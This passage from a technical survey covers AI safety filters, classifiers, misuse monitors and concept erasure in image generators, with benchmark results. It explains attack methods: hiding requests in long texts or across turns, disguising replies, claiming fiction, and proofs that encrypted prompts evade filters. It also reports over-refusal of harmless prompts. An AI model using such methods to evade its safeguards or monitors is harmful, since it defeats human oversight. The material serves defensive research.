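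Writers also have harmless prompts refused. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, describes four harmless creative prompts that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked as "violative cyber content", and a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital that GPT Image 2 refused to draw. Some refused prompts went through on a later attempt, or after the testers added that the content was fictitious. These cases are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show how weak such a barrier can be, since anyone can type that a request is fiction.

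*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates on 1,319 harmless requests from OR-Bench, a public set of questions that only sound dangerous. The models can read both images and text, and they made the refusals themselves, without a separate filter. Given the text alone, Gemma-3-12B refused 4.5% of the requests, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking 5.8% and Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct 40.0%. Adding a blank image raised these rates to 15.6%, 23.0% and 74.1%. Refusals of harmful requests also rose, from 76.9% to 92.5% for Gemma. The blank image contained no information about what the user wanted, but it changed the models' decisions much as a stricter threshold would have.

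## Why do harmless-looking prompts get past screening?

A stricter threshold helps only if the filter scores harmful requests higher than harmless ones, and it often fails to do so when the harmful requests look harmless. There are three main causes. First, the filter and the model it protects may interpret the same text differently. Second, an attacker can spread a harmful request over a long text, or over several messages that each seem innocent on their own. Third, nobody can list all the ways to word a harmful request.

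### The filter and the model read differently

A text filter learns to sort sentences into safe and unsafe, whereas an image generator learns from captioned pictures what each phrase usually looks like. The generator can draw a church from the steeple prompt because its training pictures include plenty of buildings with steeples, but the filter may find nothing in the sentence that it has learned to associate with a forbidden subject. Li, Wang and Wang (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that prompts exploiting this mismatch succeeded against six image pipelines with prompt screening 29.2% of the time on average according to one automated judge of the pictures, and 33.3% according to another.

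Latent Guard and SafeGuider reduce this problem by examining the generator's own text embeddings. But they still have to predict what the denoising network will do with an embedding, and they base that prediction only on the examples in their training data.

With language models, harmless-looking prompts often get past screening because the filter is less capable than the model it protects. Developers usually use a smaller model as the filter to keep running costs low. The larger model may understand a code, a rare language or a long chain of hints that the smaller one can't follow.

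### A proof that some prompts cannot be filtered

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, take this difference in ability to its limit. They prove that for some language models no fast prompt filter can work. The proof has four premises:

1. The model is powerful and untrusted, and some prompts make it produce harmful output.
2. A simple program can write innocent prompts, with a great deal of variety.
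3. The filter may learn from real data and from the model's answers, but it can't inspect the model's weights, and it runs much faster than the model. It must let nearly all the innocent prompts through, which rules out a filter that blocks everything.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist.

Harmless-looking prompts get past screening mainly because the filter's speed is limited. Ball and colleagues defend this limit by pointing out that a filter as powerful as the model would make the model unnecessary, and that the developer would then have to ask whether the filter itself could be trusted.

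A time-lock puzzle is quick to set but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers, because each step of the solution needs the result of the step before. The version in the proof dates from 1996 and uses repeated squaring:

answer = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, r is a random number smaller than n, t is the number of squarings, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to start with r and then square and take the remainder t times. Whoever set the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With n = 33, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver needs ten squarings to reach 16. The setter knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and multiplies 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, the setter only has to calculate 2⁴, which is also 16. When t is in the billions,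 the shortcut saves almost all the work.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a forbidden request with the puzzle's answer as the key. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A program that writes innocent prompts normally uses random digits to choose between possible next words. The attacker gives the program these digits instead, and it writes an ordinary prompt, perhaps about a holiday. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that could tell this prompt from an innocent one would in effect have solved the puzzle, which it doesn't have time to do.

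Ball and colleagues also prove versions for slower filters. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or publishes a key the attacker can use, a filter can't pick out the harmful prompts even if it runs for longer than the model, as long as it can't break the encryption. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, as SafeGuider does, provided some watermark can survive the rewriting.

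The paper also shows that some models could write harmful replies that no efficient output filter can tell from safe ones. This result applies to harms that are hard to recognise, such as a business plan that cuts costs by quietly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Plain instructions for making a bomb are much easier to recognise.

The argument's weakest point is its model, since no ordinary language model recovers random digits from a prompt and then performs billions of squarings to work out the user's request. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour is contrived, but reply that artificial-looking flaws have caused real losses before. They cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts, in which a thief used a supposedly theoretical weakness to steal more than $60 million. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but the theorem proves only that such models can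 exist, not how common they are or whether any model in use is one. A developer who trained the model and wants to keep outsiders from misusing it also has less reason to suspect that it is helping those outsiders.

Ball and colleagues conclude that a model's judgment has to be part of the model, because filters outside it can't make it safe. Their proof supports the claim about filters for the models they construct. It doesn't show that changing a model's internals would work, since it doesn't cover edited or retrained models. Capability removal might fail for other reasons.

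The premises suggest that a better filter would need more computation or access to the model's internal state, such as the activations that Anthropic's newer classifiers read.

### Requests hidden in a long text

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked the prompt and the reply separately. Cunningham and colleagues attacked that design again and found two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless text and have the model put them together, so the request never appeared whole in the prompt that the input classifier checked. An attacker could also have the model disguise its reply, and some disguised replies could be understood only alongside the request.

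Disguises like these make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with the first attack and 49% with the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model did little better than guessing under the first attack, but kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the second. An attacker who keeps looking may find a disguise that reduces capability even less.

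The exchange classifier addresses both weaknesses by reading the reply together with the request. The scattered pieces often become recognisable once the model starts to reassemble them. Cunningham and colleagues used the input classifier without any special training and let it keep reading while the model wrote.

Paid testers attacked each system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares the older design with three successors.

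| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with activation probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

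The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities, from 0.01871 to 0.00885 per thousand queries, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally weak, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is stronger. They found four attacks that got the older system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours, and one that did so with the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

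Reading every reply with a larger classifier increased computation by half. The two-stage cascade reduces this by having a small classifier read every exchange and pass anything suspicious, about 10% of the traffic, to a larger one that makes the decision. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because it doesn't block anyone. But because it has to read everything, it accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computation.

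The final system uses a linear probe on the protected model's activations instead of the small classifier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Training such a probe is awkward because each training label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a verdict at every token. Suppose a conversation opens with a greeting and ends with help on a weapon. The label is "harmful", and ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of greetings. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't set off an alarm. They then weight each token's error by how harmful the probe currently thinks the text is at that point:

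weight of a token = exp(its averaged score) / sum of exp(averaged score) over all tokens

loss = sum over all tokens of weight × prediction error

If the greeting scores −4 and a later passage scores 3, the later passage gets exp(7), or about 1,100, times as much weight, so the greeting has almost no effect on training. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training corrects it strongly. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe trained this way missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as good as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

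The probe therefore doesn't decide alone. When its score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of real traffic, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This works better than pairing two ordinary classifiers, probably because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. They compare this with the 0.38% in the report on the first Constitutional Classifiers. The fairer comparison is with the older design's 0.073% in the table, which makes the improvement modest. The final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it. Its main advantage is that it uses only 3.5% as much compute as the older design.

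Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no attack that got it to answer all eight questions. The paid attackers had found no such attack on the two-stage cascade either. According to a footnote, though, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. So a universal jailbreak may exist even when a bounty programme finds none, including in the final system.

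Little of this progress came from better input screening. The exchange classifier reads the reply, and the probe reads the model's activations. Part of the gain may also come from using a larger model, since the older output classifier was smaller than Haiku. The results still favour checking the whole exchange over judging the prompt alone.

### Requests split across several messages

An attacker can also divide a project into requests that would each pass on their own, but every request is another chance of being caught. If a project takes 50 requests and each independently has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, all 50 get through only about 0.5% of the time. The attacker can reword a failed request and try again, but repeated refusals take time and may lead to a ban.

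In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI relies on this reasoning and, like Anthropic, worries most about universal jailbreaks. It expects that anyone trying to cause severe biological harm would need repeated help with problems along the way, and that a serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of turns. The argument is weaker when each request is harmless by itself, because then nothing in any of them would trigger the filter.

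One remedy is to judge the conversation as a whole. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as email. The test used 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless sequences. A second language model, the monitor, gave each step a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

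A monitor given only the agent's latest message scored an AUC of 0.90, while one given the whole conversation scored 0.96. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations, the first monitor caught 78.4% of the harmful ones and the second caught 95.6%, so access to the earlier messages cut the share of missed cases by about four fifths.

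However, a service with millions of users couldn't interrupt one in ten harmless conversations, and the results don't show how much the monitors would catch if they interrupted harmless conversations at a rate anywhere near Anthropic's 0.05%. The monitors also often gave their first warning at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues wanted it to come between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The monitor that read everything managed this in only 16.6% of harmful conversations, and the best design in 49.5%.

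Most of the badly timed warnings came too early, often over preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. The scoring is a little harsh on the monitor that read everything, because it often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. Allowing for that, it did about as well as a similar monitor that judged only the agent's actions, which scored 43.3%. With most of the underlying models, monitors of that kind also flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused the first harmful step.

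The monitor's accuracy also depended on its instructions. Pramod and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email, rather than from the user. A monitor that read everything and judged the overall intent of the tasks did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52. When they told it to judge the agent's current action instead, the AUC rose to 0.985, and its score on split requests fell by less than 0.01.

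All these conversations are artificial. One model, Gemma 4, wrote both the agent's messages and the results of its tools, and no attacker tried to adapt to the monitors. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports success rates for attacks that do continue over several turns. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with single messages and 11.16% of the time with conversations. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. But three Amazon Nova models were easier to attack with a single message. A longer conversation also gives the attacker more tries and more feedback, so Cisco's figures can't show how much of the increase comes from splitting up the request.

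A monitor that reads one conversation at a time doesn't help if the attacker starts a new conversation for each piece of a harmful request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards that take account of earlier conversations, and monitors that read more context for accounts the company considers high-risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related measure, "safety context", which combines warning signs from different conversations. OpenAI tested it on discussions of self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. An attacker could still keep the pieces apart by using several accounts. Such measures also reduce ordinary users' privacy, since the company has to connect what they said on different occasions.

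### Too many wordings to list

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how many variations of a request a filter might face. They collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 21 are optional additions, which alone allow 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations. Counting only valid combinations of all the blocks, they estimated more than 100 million variants. A filter that stopped 99.99% of these would still let more than 10,000 through.

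The true number is larger because the count leaves out attacks that change in response to the model's answers. The count also treats each building block as fixed, although Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the published prompts because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wordings.

A blocklist can't handle numbers this large. A trained classifier handles them better, and the developer can retrain it when an attacker finds a wording it missed, but retraining may lead to more false positives for users.

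Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an example. Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to phrase requests so that the model identified software vulnerabilities its classifiers should have kept it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code to demonstrate an attack. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

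Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It says that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. It had also set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin". It is a stricter threshold, and it works only if disguising a dangerous request lowers its score by less than the margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the incident, but others can check its comparison with weaker models.

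### How long safeguards hold

Safeguards have become harder to break, at least for the subjects developers care about most. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The time its testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

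Protection varies by subject even within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker from the institute described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow group of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. He attributed the difference to how much effort companies had put into particular risks, not to the models' general ability.

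In July 2026, FAR.AI compared four leading models on 1,000 random combinations of its jailbreak building blocks and 500 combinations assembled by experts. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It also estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

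| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) attributes the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. The test can't show how much input screening contributed, because it targeted all of each company's safeguards at once, including refusal training and any checks on the reply.

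It also used only fixed attacks, and results can be very different when experts adapt their attacks to the model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5 either. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute had needed only six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI updated the safeguards after the institute's test, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version.

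## How is a capability removed from an image generator?

Developers can edit an image generator to change what it draws, so it doesn't need to screen prompts. Most edits that erase a concept still depend on the prompt's wording. An edit aimed at the word "church" won't stop the generator from drawing a church described in other words unless the edit also affects those descriptions.

### Training the network away from a word

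*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* introduced a text-dependent edit called Erased Stable Diffusion in 2023, and researchers still compare new methods with it. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the denoising network and fine-tunes a second copy. For each half-finished picture in training, the frozen network predicts the noise once with the prompt "church" and once with a blank prompt. The second copy learns to respond to "church" with this combination of the two:

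new conditional prediction = unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional)

Training minimises the squared difference between the second copy's prediction and this target (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*). Classifier-free guidance adds the difference in brackets to steer the picture towards a church, whereas the edit subtracts it. The word "church" would have no more effect than a blank prompt if η were 0, but it steers the picture away from churches when η is above 0.

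Guidance then magnifies the edit. Suppose that for one number in the latent the unconditional prediction is 0.2 and the conditional prediction is 0.6, with η at 1 and a guidance scale of 7.5. For simplicity, suppose also that the edit does not change the unconditional prediction.

| Prompt | Unconditional | Conditional | Guided value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Church", before the edit | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 3.2 |
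| "Church", after the edit | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.4 = −2.8 |
| A steeple prompt that the edit didn't reach | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 3.2 |
| A wording that the edit reached halfway | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 7.5 × 0 = 0.2 |

The edit turns a strong push towards a church into an almost equally strong push away from one, but only for prompts whose conditional prediction it changed. If the network still predicts 0.6 for the steeple prompt, it still generates the church.

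An edit aimed at one word is likely to affect some other words with similar meanings, because the text encoder gives them similar embeddings. The SafeGen paper notes that an edit aimed at "nudity" may also suppress words such as "naked". The edit can miss prompts that name adult film performers, since those names have embeddings unlike that of any word for nudity.

Zhang and colleagues tested Erased Stable Diffusion with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack program that searches for prompts that bring back an erased concept. It recovered nudity in 73% of attempts, churches in 60% and the style of Van Gogh in 36%. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports success rates from 7% to 94% for five attacks on the same method, each averaged over six concepts. The most successful attack kept the prompt unchanged and altered the random noise from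 which the picture starts. A low success rate for one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that an erasure is robust. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) had already got around seven methods that worked whenever the prompt named the concept.

### Calculating the edit directly

Fine-tuning is slower than calculating the new weights in one step. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Erased Stable Diffusion, which uses fine-tuning, takes about 40 minutes to train, while Unified Concept Editing, which uses the one-step calculation, takes about two seconds.

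Such closed-form methods mainly edit the two weight matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn a word's embedding into its key and its value. Kim and Qi give the general form. The developer chooses a harmless replacement, such as "building", and looks for the new matrix W that minimises

‖W × embedding of "church" − W₀ × embedding of "building"‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix. If the difference is zero, the layer treats "church" exactly as it used to treat "building". The formula says nothing about any other word, so many matrices satisfy it, and published methods add terms that hold the rest of the model in place. The simplest such rule is to change W₀ as little as possible. Ordinary algebra then gives the result for any embedding e:

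W × e = W₀ × e + overlap × W₀ × (embedding of "building" − embedding of "church")

overlap = (e · embedding of "church") / (embedding of "church" · embedding of "church")

For "church" itself the overlap is 1, and the layer makes the full correction. A word with an overlap of 0.9 gets nine tenths of it, and a word with an overlap of 0 gets none. Because the correction scales with the overlap, a text-dependent edit leaves a description of a church mostly uncorrected if its overlap is small, and damages an unrelated word if its overlap is large.

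The edit can fail even when the prompt uses the erased word. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used Unified Concept Editing to replace cats with dogs in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A cat still appeared in 54% of pictures when the prompts followed simple templates, down from 96% before the edit, and in 38% when the prompts had a different vocabulary and structure, down from 99%. One likely reason is that the text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt. The embedding of "cat" in a sentence therefore differs from the embedding of "cat" alone, and the embeddings of later words also carry some of its meaning.

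### SafeGen: editing the picture's side of the network

SafeGen (2024) is the best-known attempt to remove a capability without using text. Li and colleagues reasoned that nobody can list every phrase that hints at nudity, but that nude pictures closely resemble one another, so they trained the network to turn nude pictures into censored ones.

The training data consisted of 100 sets of three images: a nude picture, the same picture with a coarse mosaic over the exposed parts, and an ordinary photograph of people. An automatic tool added the mosaic, with blocks 1/25 of the picture's width and height. For each set, the program compressed the images into latents and added noise, using the same noise for the nude and censored versions. The network then predicted the noise, with a blank text in place of a prompt. Two losses compared its predictions with what they should have been:

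mosaic loss = [prediction for the nude picture − (added noise + nude latent − censored latent)]²

preservation loss = [prediction for the ordinary picture − added noise]²

total loss = 0.1 × mosaic loss + 0.9 × preservation loss

The published losses sum these errors over all the denoising steps, but a single number illustrates the idea. Suppose a number in the nude latent is 0.9, the same number in the censored latent is 0.5, and the added noise is 0.3, so the noisy value is 1.2. An ordinary network should predict 0.3, and subtracting that from 1.2 leaves 0.9, which restores the nude picture. SafeGen's target is 0.3 + 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.7, and subtracting that leaves 0.5, which produces the mosaic. The preservation loss is the ordinary training loss, and it keeps the network from censoring everyone.

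Li and colleagues chose the weights 0.1 and 0.9 after trying several pairs. With equal weights, the edit removed 98.6% of nudity, compared with 99.0% for the chosen weights, and ordinary pictures matched their prompts less well. Five random selections of 100 sets of training pictures gave almost the same results.

The researchers changed only the weights of the self-attention layers because these layers help the network recognise an exposed body as a whole. In their tests, this worked better than editing all the layers that don't process text.

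It may seem odd that training with blank text protects against prompts. But sampling uses the same edited self-attention layers for the run with the prompt and the run without it. The conditional run matters more than Li and colleagues' explanation suggests, since they mostly discuss the unconditional one. At a scale of 7.5, the guidance formula is the same as

guided prediction = 7.5 × conditional − 6.5 × unconditional

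If the edit moved only the unconditional prediction towards the mosaic, the picture would move away from it, because guidance subtracts 6.5 times that prediction. If the edit moves both predictions by 0.4, the guided prediction also moves by 0.4, because 7.5 × 0.4 − 6.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The edit therefore has to carry over to the run with text, even though training didn't include that run, and only tests can show how well it does.

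### SafeGen's results

Li and colleagues used the program NudeNet to count exposed body parts in the pictures. Their nudity removal rate is the percentage by which an edit reduces that count relative to unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested two sets of prompts optimised by the attack program SneakyPrompt (one with natural words, one with invented words), 931 sexual prompts from I2P, and 56,000 captions that a captioning model wrote for pornographic images. On the captions, SafeGen reduced the count from 4,533 to 27.

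The last column gives the FID for ordinary prompts. FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real photographs, so lower is better. The unedited model scores 20.05.

| Method | SneakyPrompt, natural words | SneakyPrompt, invented words | I2P, sexual | Captions | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.7% | 99.4% | 20.31 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 84.2% | 85.3% | 63.9% | 74.4% | 20.36 |
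| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 81.8% | 80.3% | 82.6% | 73.6% | 27.57 |
| Stable Diffusion's image checker | 71.2% | 71.4% | 74.7% | 72.9% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 64.9% | 54.1% | 47.5% | 66.4% | 18.27 |

SafeGen's average removal rate is 97.1%, compared with 78.3% for the two strongest text-dependent methods and 65.4% for the two defences that Li and colleagues call external. SafeGen and Erased Stable Diffusion both barely affect image quality, so SafeGen's advantage on this test is its higher removal rate.

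Human judges agreed with the program. In a study, 82 adults found 0.07% of SafeGen's pictures from attack prompts sexually explicit, compared with 22.35% of the pictures generated with the image checker in place. They judged that SafeGen had wrongly censored fewer than 1.4% of 1,500 ordinary pictures. SafeGen can wrongly censor nude sculptures, for example, but Li and colleagues reduced this problem by adding pictures of sculptures to the ordinary training images.

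The table provides no evidence that SafeGen is better than input screening, because the external group contains no prompt filter. That group consists of the image checker and Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is also an example of capability removal.

The 98.2% for natural-word prompts is also uncertain. Another table in the same paper gives 92.8% for SafeGen alone on a sample of these prompts, and 98.2% only when SafeGen is combined with the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. The test of loss weights, which used one image per prompt, gave 99.0% for SafeGen alone. SafeGen would still outperform the other methods in the table at any of these figures.

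A more serious gap is that Li and colleagues don't report optimising any prompts against SafeGen itself. They reproduced SneakyPrompt to make 400 optimised prompts and reused them for every defence. Their results show that SafeGen resists prompts made for other targets, which is a much easier test than facing an attacker who can try a prompt, look at the picture and adjust.

### Later tests of SafeGen

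Zheng and colleagues include SafeGen in a comparison on five sets of prompts. All the sets except I2P come from attack programs. The figures are the percentages of pictures that NudeNet flagged as unsafe. Some of the figures follow an earlier paper's protocol, so small differences mean little.

| Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 34.7 | 79.0 | 83.4 | 59.5 | 57.8 |
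| Erased Stable Diffusion | 31.2 | 58.5 | 82.7 | 50.6 | 77.5 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 8.2 | 30.8 | 43.7 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| SafeGen | 11.4 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 22.0 |

SafeGen still does far better than Erased Stable Diffusion, but it reduces unsafe pictures on I2P by only about two thirds, whereas Li and colleagues reported a 92.7% reduction in exposed body parts. The measures can differ this much because a picture counts as unsafe if even one exposed part remains. SafeGen is clearly ahead of Unified Concept Editing on MMA-Diffusion and P4D, about level on Ring-A-Bell, and slightly behind on the other two sets. A text-agnostic edit therefore isn't always better than a text-dependent one, even against prompts designed to get round forbidden words.

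*Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) found that SafeGen was also vulnerable to image prompts, and suggested that the poor quality of SafeGen's pictures kept NudeNet from detecting some of the nudity.

The older methods' scores vary a great deal between papers. On P4D, Farashah and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 26.1% for Erased Stable Diffusion, while Zheng and colleagues reported 82.7%, although the unedited model scored about the same in both papers. For Unified Concept Editing on MMA-Diffusion, the rates were 75.5% and 30.8%, respectively. As a result, the two papers disagree about which of these methods ranks higher on average. Different versions of the edits and different detector settings could explain the discrepancies. It is therefore safer to compare methods within one paper than across papers.

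### Training against attacks

Zhang and colleagues developed AdvUnlearn in 2024 to make text-dependent edits withstand attack prompts. It borrows adversarial training from image classification, where developers train a classifier on inputs designed to fool it. In each of 1,000 rounds, a program first searches for a disguised prompt that makes the current model draw the erased concept. The developer then applies the training target of Erased Stable Diffusion to that prompt instead of to the plain word.

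This made the edit more robust but damaged ordinary pictures, so Zhang and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

loss = erasure loss on the attack prompt + γ × (edited prediction − original prediction)² on harmless prompts

The harmless prompts came from a list of 243, most of them "a photo of" followed by an object. A language model had removed anything related to the erased concept from the list. For nudity, γ was 0.3.

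The choice of which part of the model to train mattered as much as the choice of loss. The table gives results for nudity, with UnlearnDiffAtk as the attack.

| Method | Part edited | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | Denoising network | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| The same, with attack prompts in training | Denoising network | 43.5% | 26.48 |
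| AdvUnlearn | Denoising network | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.34 |

In the denoising network, the harmless prompts restored picture quality but removed most of the robustness. In the text encoder, AdvUnlearn achieved reasonably good picture quality and robustness. The fifth row has the lowest attack success rate, but its FID shows that the edit ruined the generator for ordinary use.

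For "church", AdvUnlearn reduced the success rate of text-prompt attacks from Erased Stable Diffusion's 60% to 6%, with slightly better image quality. For Van Gogh's style, the rate fell from 36% to 2%. An attack that supplies learned embeddings instead of words still recovered churches 36% of the time.

A developer can also move the edited text encoder into another generator that uses the same kind of encoder. Doing so reduced the attack success rate for nudity from 95.7% to 16.2% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.1% to 61.3% in DreamShaper, a less similar model.

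AdvUnlearn takes about 15 hours to train, according to Farashah and colleagues, because it has to search for a new attack prompt in every round. When they used it to erase a celebrity, the edited model drew a recognisable face of any kind in only 70.8% of the pictures, so part of its apparent success came from drawing no person at all.

### TEA: making forbidden and harmless prompts look alike

TEA, Farashah and colleagues' method, also edits only the text encoder, but it needs no attack prompts and trains in about five seconds. A language model wrote 50 prompts containing nudity and five harmless versions of each, for 250 pairs in total. A pair for removing churches might be "a wedding in a church" and "a wedding in a town hall".

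Training then alternates between a small network, called the discriminator, and the text encoder. The discriminator predicts from each word's embedding whether it came from a forbidden prompt or a harmless one. The text encoder learns to produce embeddings that the discriminator misclassifies. A second loss keeps the embeddings of harmless prompts close to those of the original encoder, since the encoder could otherwise fool the discriminator by giving every prompt the same embeddings.

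The reasoning behind this is that the denoising network sees a prompt only through its embeddings. If it receives the same embeddings for forbidden and harmless prompts, it must draw the same kinds of picture for both. Farashah and colleagues prove a version of this for embeddings that are only similar:

rate for forbidden prompts ≤ rate for harmless prompts + largest gap

The rates are the shares of prompts that produce the forbidden content. The gap is how much more often the best possible classifier flags embeddings of forbidden prompts than embeddings of harmless ones. If 1% of harmless prompts produce a church, and that classifier flags 60% of the forbidden prompts and 50% of the harmless ones, then the gap is 10 percentage points and at most 11% of the forbidden prompts can produce a church.

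The guarantee holds only on average and for prompts like those the developer collected, while an attacker looks for unusual ones. Training also closes only the gaps that a small discriminator can find.

Farashah and colleagues compared all the words of each prompt. When they compared only the words that mention nudity, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 1.2% to 28.3%. This supports the idea that the text encoder spreads a word's meaning across the rest of the prompt, where an edit aimed at that word alone would miss it.

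On Stable Diffusion 1.4, attacks from three prompt sets succeeded an average of 1.1% of the time against TEA, compared with 1.4% against AdvUnlearn, 32.6% against Erased Stable Diffusion and 92.6% against the unedited model. TEA's ordinary pictures also matched their prompts better than AdvUnlearn's. Unlike many older edits, TEA also works on newer generators. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the average attack success rate from 42.8% to 7.5%, while the better of two competing methods reduced it to 24.9%. However, TEA's ordinary pictures matched their prompts slightly less well than either competitor's.

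FLUX.1-dev uses two of the same text encoders as Stable Diffusion 3.5, so Farashah and colleagues copied the edited encoders into it without further training. NudeNet still flagged many of the resulting pictures. The researchers looked at the flagged pictures and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. They then used LlavaGuard, a model trained to judge whether an image is safe, to rate the same pictures.

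| Prompt set | NudeNet, before | NudeNet, after | LlavaGuard, before | LlavaGuard, after |
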